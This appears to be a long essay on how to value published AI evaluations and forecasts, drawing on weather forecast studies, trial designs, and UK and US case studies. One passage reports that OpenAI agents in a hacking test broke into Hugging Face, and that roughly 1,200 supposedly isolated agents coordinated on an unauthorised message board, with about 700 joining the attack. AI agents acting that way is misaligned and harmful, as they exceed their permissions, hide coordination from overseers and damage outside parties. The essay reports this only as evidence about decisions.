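The safeguards test is worth 4 to the regulator if she would otherwise learn nothing new. If there is a 60% chance that another institute will give her an equally good result in time, publication adds 40% of 4, or 1.6. If she would certainly have read the newspaper's account of a similar test, and that less reliable account is worth 3 to her, publication adds 1.

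Often another source would have provided the same information later, so a publication's value comes only from the decisions made before then. Suppose a new test method improves a regulator's decision about one model a month, and each improvement is worth 4. If someone else would have published the method three months later, the first publication affects three decisions and is worth 12. Counting every decision over five years would give 240, which is 20 times too high.

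This correction is probably large for a forecast of something many people are watching, since a capability that METR measures in March may be obvious to every user by June. It should be smaller for information that only the evaluator can get, such as the internal data behind METR's study of Anthropic. Without that study, outsiders might have had to wait for the company to publish. An institute that wants to add the most value should therefore prefer questions that nobody else will answer in time, even if other questions are more popular.

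### The cost of waiting

Information can also arrive too late to be worth having. The safeguards test lowers the regulator's expected loss from 8 to 4. But if waiting for the result adds a loss of 5, because people go without a useful model in the meantime, her total is 9 and she should decide without the test. In general, waiting is worthwhile only if the value of the information exceeds the loss from the delay. She should accept the same delay for perfect information, which is worth 6.

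The value of waiting for another test falls quickly after the first good one, so a delay that was easily justified for the first could be far too long for the second. Suppose the regulator could run a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first test's. If the first result were positive, she would keep the safeguards whatever the second test found. If it were negative, a positive second result would raise her probability to about 0.31, just above her threshold. Counting both cases, the second test would be worth only 0.24 to her, compared with 4 for the first.

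Studying a question also takes time that people could spend acting on it. Cook's appendix has a simple model of this, which he warns is highly flawed. The model assumes that someone stops working to think about AI timelines and then works more effectively until AGI arrives. For example, a researcher who has ten years left and would become 20% more productive could think for up to 20 months without lowering her expected total output. If there is only a one-in-four chance that thinking will change her plans, the limit falls to just under six months. A published forecast can save many people most of this time, and an institute should count the saving as a benefit.

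### Demanding more evidence before regulating AI

The same calculation is relevant to whether governments should wait for more evidence before regulating AI. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprotected. People who agree that more evidence would be useful can still disagree about how likely the danger is, how long better evidence will take, and what should happen in the meantime.

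Suppose people are already using the model in the safeguards example, and the test result will come halfway through the model's life. Both the harm and the cost of safeguards are spread evenly over that life, and the regulator can add or remove safeguards at any time. The table shows her expected loss for two priors.

| What she does | Prior of 0.2 | Prior of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never requires safeguards | 8 | 16 |
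| Always requires safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| Waits without safeguards, then follows the test | 6 | 11.5 |
| Waits with safeguards, then follows the test | 7 | 8.5 |

With either prior, she does best by using the test. Until the result arrives, she should leave the model alone if her prior is 0.2 and require safeguards if it is 0.4, because her threshold for this temporary decision is still 0.25. The government's need for more evidence is therefore a reason to run the test, but not a reason to leave the model without safeguards while it runs. Whether to require safeguards during the test depends on the evidence the government already has.

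The answer also depends on whether the regulator can remove safeguards once she has required them. If she couldn't, then at a prior of 0.4 she would choose between always requiring them, at a loss of 10, and waiting without them, at a loss of 11.5, so she should require them at once. Doubt that governments repeal unnecessary rules is a good reason to oppose temporary ones, but at this prior it doesn't support waiting. At a prior of 0.2, being unable to remove safeguards makes no difference, because she would wait without them anyway.

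These results assume that acting later works as well as acting now. Before the famine in Somalia, donors waited so long that aid agencies needed nearly twice as much money. If a dangerous model's weights were already public, safeguards might not work at all. Either problem would make waiting without safeguards worse.

Waiting also helps only if someone is gathering evidence that could change the decision. A regulator with a prior of 0.4 who waits without safeguards expects to lose 8 by the halfway point, compared with 5 if she had used temporary safeguards. If nobody has run the test by then, she has taken on the extra expected loss without learning anything. A government that asks for more evidence should therefore say which result would change its decision and make sure someone has the money and access to run the necessary test.

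## Estimating the value afterwards from changed behaviour

Once an assessment is public, its publisher can observe what readers do next, but not what they would have done without it. Researchers have four main ways to estimate the difference.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | People with and without an offer of the information | Many decision-makers, and a way to keep the information from some of them | The information spreads, or the sample is too small |
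| Natural experiment | Similar events for which the information happened to be better or worse | Many events, and errors that arise by chance | Whatever caused the error also affected the outcome |
| Willingness to pay | The information and the money people would give up for it | Buyers who know how good the information is | Buyers leave out the benefits to other people |
| Tracing | The decision and the earlier plans on record | Dated documents and candid witnesses | Other causes fit the same records |

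The cost-loss model shows what a weather forecast would be worth to someone who responds perfectly. Economists have used the first three methods to measure what real people gain from forecasts, and this work is most developed for weather.

### A monsoon forecast for some villages

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to decide how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will start. A late start shortens the growing season and lowers yields. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested whether a forecast of the start date would help. They offered the forecast to farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages, insurance against a late monsoon to farmers in another 50, and nothing to farmers in 100 more. They randomised whole villages and chose villages some distance apart, so that farmers who got the forecast would be less likely to share it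 with farmers in the other groups.

The forecast came out about 40 days before the rain. The researchers told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the monsoon's true date in 37 of the past 50 years. They also asked farmers, before and after the offer, when they expected the monsoon. Farmers' later expectations were 26% closer to the true date in the forecast villages than in the villages with no offer.

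That year's forecast was for an average monsoon, which was good news for farmers who had expected a late one and bad news for those who had expected an early one. The most pessimistic third of farmers raised their investment in farming by 0.31 standard deviations. The most optimistic third appeared to cut theirs by 0.08, though this could be chance, and the middle third did not change theirs. Looking only at average investment might have missed much of the response, because the rises and cuts partly cancel out.

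The forecast also seems to have left families better off. Food consumption per person was 7% higher in the forecast villages, and an index of overall welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, about half the effect of a large irrigation scheme. Both results are only just statistically significant. The evidence on profits is weaker. Pessimists who had invested more also harvested more, but their profits were higher only in an analysis that excluded farmers hit by floods in July.

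The experiment was possible because farmers had no other good long-range forecast. The only widely available one was for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, which is a poor guide to when it will reach Telangana. The experiment covered a single year, in which the forecast was right. A forecast that is right about three years in four will sometimes lead farmers to plant too much or too little, so its average value over many years is probably lower than its value in that year.

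### Wrong forecasts and deaths

The US National Weather Service gives its temperature forecasts to everyone, so there is no group without forecasts to use as a comparison. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) uses the forecasts' errors instead. It matches every death in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the actual temperature in that county and the previous day's forecast. Extreme temperatures kill people whatever the forecast, so the paper holds the actual temperature fixed and examines how deaths varied with the forecast error.

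When the forecast daily average was above 30°C, each degree the forecast was too low added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people over six days. In a county of a million people, which normally has about 22 deaths a day, that is about 0.7 extra deaths over the six days. Each degree too high made almost no difference (0.002). Accuracy saves lives only because of this asymmetry. If forecasts that were too high had prevented as many deaths as forecasts that were too low added, the errors would have cancelled out.

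Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the standard deviation of forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year, and their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1,000 to 3,500. Only about 50 of those lives would be saved on the hottest days, because there are only about six such days a year. Nearly 1,300 would be saved on days between 15°C and 30°C, because those days are far more common, even though each error does less harm.

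Forecasts can affect deaths only if people act on them, and time-use surveys and electricity records show that people do. On hot days with the same actual temperature, a forecast one degree higher reduced leisure by 40 minutes over six days and added 28 minutes of household work. Homes also used slightly more electricity. The data don't show which responses prevent deaths.

The method requires forecast errors to be random. Forecasters already use everything they know, so the remaining errors should be unpredictable. But some kinds of weather could be both hard to forecast and deadly for other reasons. That is less likely because the results barely changed when the researchers accounted for humidity, wind and pollution.

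At $9.5 million per life, the 2,200 lives are worth $21 billion a year. Yet the researchers estimate that people would pay only $2.1 billion for the improvement, because that figure allows for what people give up when they act on a forecast. The $2.1 billion estimate is less reliable, since it combines a $3.9 billion gain on warm days with apparent losses on colder ones. The difference still matters for AI. The regulator's safeguards test prevents expected harm of 6.4, but it leads her to spend an average of 2.4 on safeguards, so its value is 4. A study that counted only the harm avoided would overstate that value by 60%.

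### Hurricane forecasts since 2005

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, had data on spending as well as damage. They studied the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022, using the wind forecasts for each county one to three days before landfall. Their argument has four steps:

1. **Spending follows forecasts.** Counties with a forecast of more than 30 metres per second received about $36 million more in federal money for emergency protection, such as evacuations and temporary levees, than counties with a forecast below 5.
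2. **Errors are expensive.** For the same actual wind and rain, damage was about $220 million higher in a county where the forecast had been 8 to 10 metres per second too low. A forecast can't change the wind, so it must have changed how well people prepared.
3. **Smaller errors save money.** In counties with hurricane-force winds, costs rose by about $5.5 million for each unit of squared error. Call this β. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors, the average squared error is σ², the expected cost of errors is βσ², and a small reduction in σ saves 2σβ per unit. With σ at 1.4, that is about $15 million per county and hurricane for each metre per second.
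4. **Forecasts improved faster after 2007.** That year the government set up a programme to improve them, and errors began to shrink by 3% a year instead of 0.4%. Compared with the old trend, this reduced total costs by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The programme spent about $250 million on research and operations from 2009 to 2019.

The third step doesn't need full records of what households and governments spend to protect themselves, which nobody has, because it assumes that people already choose the protection that minimises their expected total cost. Slightly more or less protection would then leave the total unchanged. The experiments with officials give some reason to doubt that assumption. The first step uses federal records that don't give dates, so some of the spending it counts as protective may have come after the storm.

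The estimates have also changed between drafts. Molina and Rudik first put the saving at 5% of costs since 2009. Their December 2023 draft put it at 19%, or $5 billion per hurricane, and another version put it at 23% and $2 billion. Shrader and colleagues first estimated 1,700 lives a year instead of 2,200. In every version, better forecasts are worth far more than they cost, but the figures depend heavily on how the researchers model the data.

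### What people would pay

Public forecasts are free, so no market price shows how much people value them. Researchers can create a price by selling the information in an experiment, as they did with the Brazilian officials and their lottery tickets. Burlig and colleagues did the same in Telangana. A summary by Burlig, Jina and colleagues reports that farmers would pay as much for the forecast as for insurance that pays out about 20% of average crop revenue if the monsoon is late.

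An offer like this covers every use the buyer has in mind, including ones the researchers didn't think of. But it depends on how good the buyer believes the information is. *Weathering Climate Change* describes a laboratory-style experiment in which farmers who had seen false alarms made worse decisions in later rounds and offered less for a real forecast service. Even a well-calibrated forecast produces some false alarms, so buyers may undervalue it after a run of bad luck. Warnings about AI disasters would be especially likely to be undervalued this way, because most of them should be followed by no disaster.

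The other option is a survey, but respondents may replace the scenario in the question with one they find more believable, and they may ignore some of the information they are given. *Valuing publicly sponsored research projects* estimates how much each habit affected the answers and simulates what people would have said if they had done neither.

Surveys and damage records can also give very different values for the same thing. According to Molina and Rudik, surveys suggest that households in at-risk areas value recent improvements in hurricane forecasts at about $300 million a year. Their own estimate of $2 billion per hurricane comes to about $3.5 billion a year, since 26 hurricanes struck in the 15 years after 2007. This difference is probably partly because insurers and the federal government pay for much of the damage, so households have no reason to count it. An AI company asked what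 it would pay for a safety evaluation would leave out harm to other people for the same reason.

### Tracing one decision

If only one body can make a decision, researchers have no other body to compare it with, but they can look for signs of the assessment's influence in drafts, minutes, emails and interviews. Similar records exist for hurricanes. Miami-Dade County, for example, was awarded more than $13 million for protective measures before Hurricane Irma, including over 9,500 hours of police overtime. Records of what the county did can't show what it would have done with a worse forecast.

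A document is better evidence that an assessment made a difference if the document would be unlikely to exist otherwise. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% probability that a report changed a new rule on AI. This probability and the others in the table are invented.

| What the researcher finds | Chance of finding it if the report changed the rule | Chance if it didn't | New probability that it did |
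|---|---|---|---|
| The final rule cites the report | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| A week after publication, a figure in the draft changed to match the report | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| The drafts show no such change | 70% | 97% | 15% |

The citation is weak evidence that the report influenced the rule, because officials often cite reports that support what they had already decided. The change in the draft is much stronger evidence, because it would be an odd coincidence if the report had not influenced it. Interviews also vary in how strong they are as evidence. An official who says the report persuaded her may be flattering the institute that is interviewing her, while an opponent of the rule who blames the report has less reason to exaggerate its merits.

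Tracing is most likely to mislead when an institute picks the cases itself, because it will remember its successes. It would do better to list in advance every decision that its report might affect, ask the officials what they plan to do, and investigate every decision on the list afterwards. Even then, tracing gives only the probability that the report changed a decision and doesn't show whether the new decision was better.

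### Which conditions AI assessments meet

Four conditions make it possible to value weather forecasts from people's behaviour. AI assessments meet them to very different degrees.

| Condition | Weather forecasts | Near-term capability results | Forecasts of rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | New forecasts every day | New results for each major model, but the tests keep changing | The event may never happen, or happen only once |
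| Quick resolution | Days or weeks | Weeks or months, as people use the model | Often decades |
| Many independent decision-makers | Thousands of counties, millions of households | Many companies and public agencies, but few regulators | A few governments and developers |
| A measured outcome | Deaths, damage, food consumption | Sometimes, such as the cost of correcting a model's mistakes | Only the absence of a disaster, in most cases |

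Even weather data contain less independent evidence than they seem to. Molina and Rudik have 95,263 observations, one for each county and hurricane, but they allow for correlation between counties up to 400 kilometres apart because neighbouring counties face the same storm and often the same forecast error. Companies that all read the same AI evaluation would create a similar problem, because one misleading result could affect them all.

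A natural experiment with capability results might still work. Suppose two AI models make the same number of mistakes on companies' invoices, but a published evaluation gave one a much higher score. If companies rely on the score, they would probably check the overrated model's work less often and pay more to correct its mistakes. This would be like comparing days with the same temperature but different forecasts. The researcher would need companies' private records and would have to rule out other differences between the models, such as better advertising for the overrated one.

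None of this would work for a forecast of catastrophe. If a precaution halved the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, a researcher would need about 4,700 years with the precaution and another 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the number of disasters. A shorter period with no disaster could mean that the precaution worked or that it was never needed.

Researchers can still measure whether such a forecast changed beliefs and actions. To put a value on those changes, they have to assume a probability of disaster, because safeguards are worth requiring only if the risk is above the government's action threshold. People who disagree with the forecast will therefore also disagree about its value, and data on the government's behaviour will not resolve that disagreement.

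### A trial with public agencies

Public agencies that buy AI software would suit a randomised trial of near-term capability results, because there are thousands of them and they often have to publish their contracts. Suppose an institute has published an evaluation showing that a popular AI system writes routine letters well but makes frequent mistakes on benefit claims. The trial could run as follows:

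1. Recruit agencies that expect to buy the system within a year. Ask each buyer how often the system will make mistakes on each task, and whether staff will check its work.
2. Give a random half of the agencies a 45-minute briefing on the evaluation. Give the others a briefing of the same length on some other part of buying software, so that both groups get equal attention.
3. A year later, collect the contracts and the instructions to staff. People who don't know which agencies had which briefing then record what each agency checks.
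4. Compare the share of agencies in each group whose checks fit the evaluation, meaning that staff check the claims but not the letters.

The outcome to measure is how well buyers' behaviour fits the evaluation, rather than how cautious they become, because some will start out too trusting and others too wary. As with the farmers, their opposite reactions could cancel out in a simple average. The institute could also compare what the agencies spend on checking and on correcting mistakes. This would express the effect in money, but a single costly failure could distort the comparison, as the floods distorted farm profits.

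The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose 32% of agencies would make the right checks without the briefing, and attending it adds 10.3 percentage points, as the session on tax letters did in Brazil. The table shows how many agencies each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Share of invited agencies that attend | Effect on the whole invited group (percentage points) | Agencies needed in each group |
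|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.3 | 340 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 530 |
| 38%, as in Brazil | 3.9 | 2,300 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 130,000 |

If attendance halves, the institute needs roughly four times the sample, so it should ask agencies to commit to a date before it assigns them to a group. The result will then apply only to agencies willing to come, though. The institute will also need a larger sample if agencies copy each other's contracts. If it had to randomise neighbouring agencies in groups of ten, and the correlation between choices within a group was 0.1, it would need 1.9 times as many agencies.

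Changes in belief are easier to detect than changes in behaviour. About 250 buyers in each group would be enough to detect a change in belief of a quarter of a standard deviation. Shrader and colleagues note that many information experiments find an effect on beliefs but not on actions, possibly because the samples are small. A trial of this size could therefore easily find that buyers had changed their minds but miss a real change in their contracts.

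Vivalt's planned trial of how forecasts affect decisions could provide better figures for these calculations, but no design or results seem to have been published yet. She and her colleagues have also studied how researchers can use forecasts of an experiment's results to choose its sample size. This would help in planning an experiment on how buyers respond to AI evaluations, because nobody knows how strong that response is.

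The evaluation is already public, so some agencies in the comparison group may read it anyway, and the trial would measure what a briefing adds to publication. To measure the effect of access to the evaluation, the institute could give it to a random half of the agencies three months before releasing it to everyone, and compare the contracts signed in those three months. This would work only for results that are safe to hold back and unlikely to leak, and few agencies would sign a contract that quickly. If one in ten did, the institute would have to recruit ten times as many agencies to compare the same number of contracts.

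## Which decisions published AI assessments have changed

The evidence that published AI assessments have changed decisions comes from individual cases, not trials. To judge each case, we need to know what was published, what decision followed, who claims the assessment led to that decision, and what would probably have happened without it.

### A tournament and $25 million for benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute's best public case comes from a tournament in late 2022, in which subject experts and forecasters debated the risk of global catastrophes. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a median probability of 7.5% that it would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best AI system in 2030 to score about 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU, two standard benchmarks at the time. Rising scores on those tests were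 therefore unlikely to settle the argument.

On November 10, 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for new benchmarks that would test AI agents on difficult real-world tasks (Cotra, 2023). By the time the programme closed in July 2024, Open Philanthropy had funded $25 million in grants, including $532,400 to the forecasting site Metaculus for tournaments that compare the forecasts of AI models and people.

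Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, says the tournament partly inspired this programme. He says it mattered because forecasters expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and because progress on those benchmarks would not resolve disagreements about AI's effects. He adds that the institute was told of the tournament's role, and that the public text cites it.

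Open Philanthropy's text supports his second reason but not his first. It mentions the tournament in two footnotes, and neither refers to AI reaching the top of the benchmarks. One cites the tournament as an example of how debate often fails to produce agreement. The other contrasts it with the institute's adversarial collaboration, where people did disagree on the crux of whether evaluators would find dangerous capabilities by 2030. The concerned group's median was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%, and the sceptics said such a finding would make them more concerned. Open Philanthropy calls this preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests can change minds.

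The main text gives other reasons for the programme. AI models were improving surprisingly fast, experts disagreed about what would come next, and researchers on all sides increasingly thought existing benchmarks were inadequate. Open Philanthropy names task suites by METR and Anthropic as examples of what it wanted to fund. It would therefore probably have paid for new benchmarks without the tournament. The institute's work may have had more influence on which benchmarks Open Philanthropy paid for, by strengthening the case for realistic tasks over another written exam. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also commented on a draft, so the footnotes may not show the institute's full influence.

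Research that influences a large programme can still have only modest value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the programme would not have happened without the tournament, and that the programme's grants did 20% more good than the next best use of the money. The tournament's contribution is then 0.1 × 0.2 × $25 million, or $500,000. Both percentages are invented, and the second could be negative, for example because better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Open Philanthropy considered this risk and decided that the benefits outweighed it.

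The programme was meant to help researchers agree about what AI could soon do. In February 2025 the foundation launched a second request for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* warns that developers are deploying models faster than anyone can evaluate their risks. The first round of grants evidently did not solve that problem, though it might have been worse without them.

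### Britain's response to Mythos

In a more recent case, the decision-makers themselves cite an assessment as a reason for what they did. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's new model, Mythos. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers to business leaders, cites the institute's findings that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any model the institute had tested before, and that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The ministers asked company boards to discuss cyber security, obtain a government-backed security certificate and sign up for free warnings of possible attacks.

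Six days later, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to companies that run essential services. The letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cites the same evaluation and tells them to assess the risks from the newest AI models and take appropriate action. But it describes Mythos as "incrementally" more capable than earlier models, whereas the ministers wrote "substantially". A company that received only one of the letters could have got a very different impression of the same test.

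Some of the evaluation's warnings also didn't reach readers. According to The Record, the institute stressed significant limitations that make it hard to compare its tests with real attacks, but Kendall and Jarvis don't mention any.

The ministers' account is better evidence than an outside publisher's claim. But Kendall's department runs the institute, so ministers have an obvious reason to give it credit, and the letter praises it as the most advanced body of its kind in any government.

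British officials would probably have warned businesses even without the AI Security Institute's results. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was reacting to Anthropic's own announcement when he said the company "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", as City AM's *Bank of England* reports. Finance chiefs from the Bank and the Treasury were already due to meet about the threat when the AI minister described the institute's results, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. The institute added independent confirmation of the company's claims and showed how fast such capabilities were growing.

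Anthropic's announcement was also a published claim about what its model could do, so this case may be stronger evidence for the value of publishing in general than for the value of the institute's evaluation. Anthropic had held Mythos back from general release, so outsiders could not have discovered its abilities by using it. Ministers could have received the institute's results privately, so publishing them mainly helped people outside government, such as the companies Black wrote to, who could follow a link to the evaluation and read it.

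It is less clear whether anyone did anything new in response. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledge that the steps they recommend are the same as for ordinary cyber threats, and Black refers to duties that companies already had. On April 22, a financial industry group convened by the Bank said the sector was prepared, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). A researcher could check whether more companies obtained the security certificate after April 15, but news of Mythos itself would account for part of any increase.

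The Bank of England's own plans changed more clearly. On April 1, before the Mythos announcement, it told Parliament it was adding AI scenarios to its cyber stress tests. By July, Bailey (2026) expected those tests to put more weight on attacks that disrupt many firms at once. The Bank was also considering whether firms should be able to rebuild important systems from scratch or keep a minimum service running on a separate system.

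These dated records make it likely that something changed the Bank's plans between April and July, but they don't show how much of the change was due to the institute. Bailey says the Bank had focused on the subject since the release of Mythos and had drawn on a range of sources, including the institute's evaluation of another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK Finance (2026), a trade body for banks, notes that the Bank's July report on financial stability used the institute's tests.

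Official decisions can also build on one another. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms to plan for the new risks. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) shows that the committee endorsed this request. Counting the two as separate decisions changed by the institute would exaggerate its influence, because the second depended on the first.

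### What METR can point to

METR's influence on decisions is harder to trace than the British institute's. METR (2025) says its work will directly inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of AI risks. METR (2026) lists the results so far, including its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, reviews of companies' risk assessments, and testing software that at least one government unit uses. These examples show that companies and officials work with METR, but not that its findings changed their decisions.

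METR's clearest public influence is on other evaluators. When Open Philanthropy asked for new benchmarks in 2023, it recommended METR's format for writing test tasks, which the British institute was already using. The shared format may have saved other teams a lot of work, but it affects outside decisions only through the evaluations those teams produce.

METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its funders evidently expect its work to be useful, but their expectation isn't evidence that the work has influenced decisions.

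It is hard to find an official document that cites a finding by METR or Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, as the reason for a law or an order. The same is true of the *International AI Safety Report*, which recommends no policy, so even an official who relied on it might credit whoever proposed one. AI companies' own tests have had clearer effects, such as OpenAI's stricter controls on Astra, but a company doesn't have to publish a test to act on it.

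### A report and the event it describes

It is especially hard to tell whether a report about an accident led to a decision, because the accident alone might have led to the same one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published reports on the breach on August 26, according to Fortune. OpenAI had already announced its two-week pause in some training on August 18, Axios reported, so publishing the reports can't have caused the pause. The company's private investigation could have, because OpenAI had known since July that its agents were probably responsible.

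The order of events doesn't show whether the reports influenced later decisions. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. The breach itself, which Hugging Face had disclosed in July, might have been enough to prompt the inquiry, and so might what the reports revealed about it.

A researcher can separate the effect of the reports from that of the first news of the breach by looking for decisions that depend on something only the reports contained. For example, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. If another developer started monitoring messages between its agents a week after the reports came out, the reports would be a likely cause. A general tightening of security would be weaker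 evidence, because the first news of the breach might have been enough to prompt it.

### Confidential influence and citations

Rosenberg says most of his institute's influence is confidential. The institute has informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards they need as their models become more capable, mainly against biological and cyber attacks. It has also advised senior US national security officials and given presentations to bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. Some of those security officials became interested after ForecastBench, the institute's comparison of AI and human forecasters, suggested that AI could match the best humans in about a year, but their interest doesn't show that the result changed any decisions.

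There are good reasons for keeping such work secret. A company may not want attackers to know which dangers it considers most likely, and officials may speak more freely if they know their advisers won't quote them. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the institute changed a policy or merely supported what a company had already chosen. One reader replied to Rosenberg that AI companies would probably have behaved the same without the institute's help, and that its advice might have made their policies worse. Neither offered public evidence that would settle the question.

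The institute has shown its funders the details of these cases and asked them to judge how valuable the cases were. This is better than no check, but the funders may want to believe that they were right to support the institute. An independent reviewer could sign a confidentiality agreement, choose the cases, and interview the officials and company staff involved. Without revealing any secrets, the reviewer could then publish a verdict on how much difference the institute made. Marcus Abramovitch, a critic of forecasting, has offered to sign such an agreement and says he might change his mind.

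An institute's confidential advice to a company is also weak evidence for the value of publishing. The company may have sought the advice because it knew of the institute's publications, but the institute would need to show that the company would not have consulted it otherwise.

Rosenberg also uses citations as evidence of wider influence. The *International AI Safety Report*, *The Economist* and the *New York Times* have all cited the institute's work, and the institute has targets for increasing its prominent citations. Abramovitch accepts citations as a reasonable measure for some research organisations. But counting citations gives a footnote in Open Philanthropy's request for proposals the same weight as a mention in a newspaper. A citation target could also draw the institute towards subjects that interest journalists and away from less newsworthy questions that officials may need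 answered.

### The dispute over funding

The shortage of public cases led to an argument in 2026 over whether charities should keep paying for forecasting. Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years on it. He points out that the movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, can show results from its other causes, such as lives saved from malaria and hens freed from cages. He sees very little evidence that forecasts have led to demonstrably better decisions. He thinks people started with a tool they enjoyed and then looked for a problem it could solve.

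Abramovitch's total is plausible but hard to confirm. The $44 million that Open Philanthropy reported is less than half of it, but excludes other funders and any later grants. He also seems to include investments in companies such as Manifold.

Rosenberg replied, declaring his interest as the institute's co-founder and chief executive. He shares many of Abramovitch's concerns and says forecasting research has had far less impact than he had hoped. But he thinks its benefits are widely spread and hard to measure, like those of a think tank or a website that publishes public data. Since governments and charities are spending billions of dollars on AI policy, he thinks it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on better forecasts.

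Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it. He asked Rosenberg to estimate the dollar value of each changed decision and how much the institute had raised the probability of the change.

Rosenberg's comparison with think tanks explains why evidence is scarce, but it would apply just as well to research that had no effect. Abramovitch's comparison with malaria is unfair because charities can count deaths in places with and without mosquito nets, while an AI policy may depend on a single government. His request for two numbers is more reasonable, because the institute could provide rough estimates even for a single case.

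To take the benchmark programme as an example, if the tournament's contribution was worth about $500,000, the institute would need dozens of similar successes, or a few much larger ones, to justify the tens of millions of dollars that Abramovitch says it has received. Most of the institute's value would therefore have to come from its confidential work or from effects that nobody has traced.

Projects that take less time don't need to achieve as much. The organiser of an annual survey, in which hundreds of people predict AI progress over the coming year, spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition and guesses that helpers spent another 20 to 60. He still thought running it again was a borderline decision. The survey was meant to show how fast AI was moving compared with people's expectations and to identify good forecasters, not to inform important decisions directly.

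Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its main AI fund. It gave no reason in its notice, so the closure doesn't show that it agrees with Abramovitch. Forecasting projects may still face a stricter test, because they will presumably have to compete for funding with other ways of making AI safer. Rosenberg broadly accepts that comparison, since most of his institute's funding has gone to projects about AI.

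### Why ministers and officials don't use forecasts

The executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, agrees that officials rarely use forecasts. A former senior policy adviser at the Treasury, he gives several reasons:

- **Forecasters answer the wrong questions.** Senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. People who built AI forecasting tools told him that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.
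- **Officials don't have time.** He has asked dozens of them about the large forecasting reports that charities pay for. Most laughed and said they were too busy, and some had never heard of the forecasting platforms.
- **Numbers get removed on the way to the minister.** A minister's private office will probably send back a paper that contains a raw percentage because it is too technical. He worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.
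- **Small gains in accuracy don't matter to them.** Like the superforecaster at Founders Pledge, he finds that decision-makers don't care about a difference of two percentage points.

He thinks forecasts are most useful when they reveal disagreement. Suppose two advisers both tell the regulator in the safeguards example that a model "could" be dangerous. She may think they agree. If one means 10% and the other 50%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of her 25% threshold, so finding out why they differ could change her decision. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, quoted in Harvard Kennedy School (2026), says experts use phrases such as "a distinct possibility" for anything from 20% to 80%.

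The director's account rests on his own conversations, and he has an interest in the result because he wants funders to spend less on research and platforms and more on the kind of practical training he provides. He says he once failed to get funding for workshops that both the Bank of England and the team that trains 50,000 British policy officials wanted. But Karger, whose institute does a lot of that research, shares his main complaint. He told the Harvard conference that forecasters should start with questions policymakers care about instead of questions from the academic literature.

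The letter about Mythos is an exception, because in it two ministers cited a number from a technical evaluation. They could use it without understanding probability, since anyone can see that doubling every four months is faster than doubling every eight. The evaluators also worked in Kendall's department, so the result didn't have to be brought in from outside. A forecaster may therefore have more influence by working with a minister's staff and giving them one simple comparison than by making the forecast slightly more accurate.

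Rosenberg expects AI to remove some of the obstacles. He thinks it may soon produce good forecasts at less than a hundredth of the current cost, and officials could then ask their own questions and supply confidential documents, which would make forecasts easier to fit to real decisions. It would also reduce the value of publishing many human forecasts, because readers could get similar answers from AI.

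### Forecasters who underestimate AI

If officials started relying on forecasts, they would also repeat the forecasters' mistakes. Rosenberg says typical experts and superforecasters have often, with some exceptions, underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. Their record is less clear on how widely people will use AI, how it will affect society and how dangerous it will be.

According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, and experts gave 24.6%. These second-hand figures probably exaggerate the error, because even a well-calibrated forecaster would look too sceptical if judged only on events that happened. A fair test would also include the advances that didn't happen.

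A biased forecast can still be useful if it distinguishes high risks from low ones. Suppose the regulator has to decide which of many models need safeguards, which cost 10 and prevent a harm of 40. Two thirds of the models have a 40% chance of being dangerous, and one third have a 10% chance. She can't tell the two groups apart, but forecasters can. Their only error is that they always halve the true probability, so they report 20% for the riskier models and 5% for the others.

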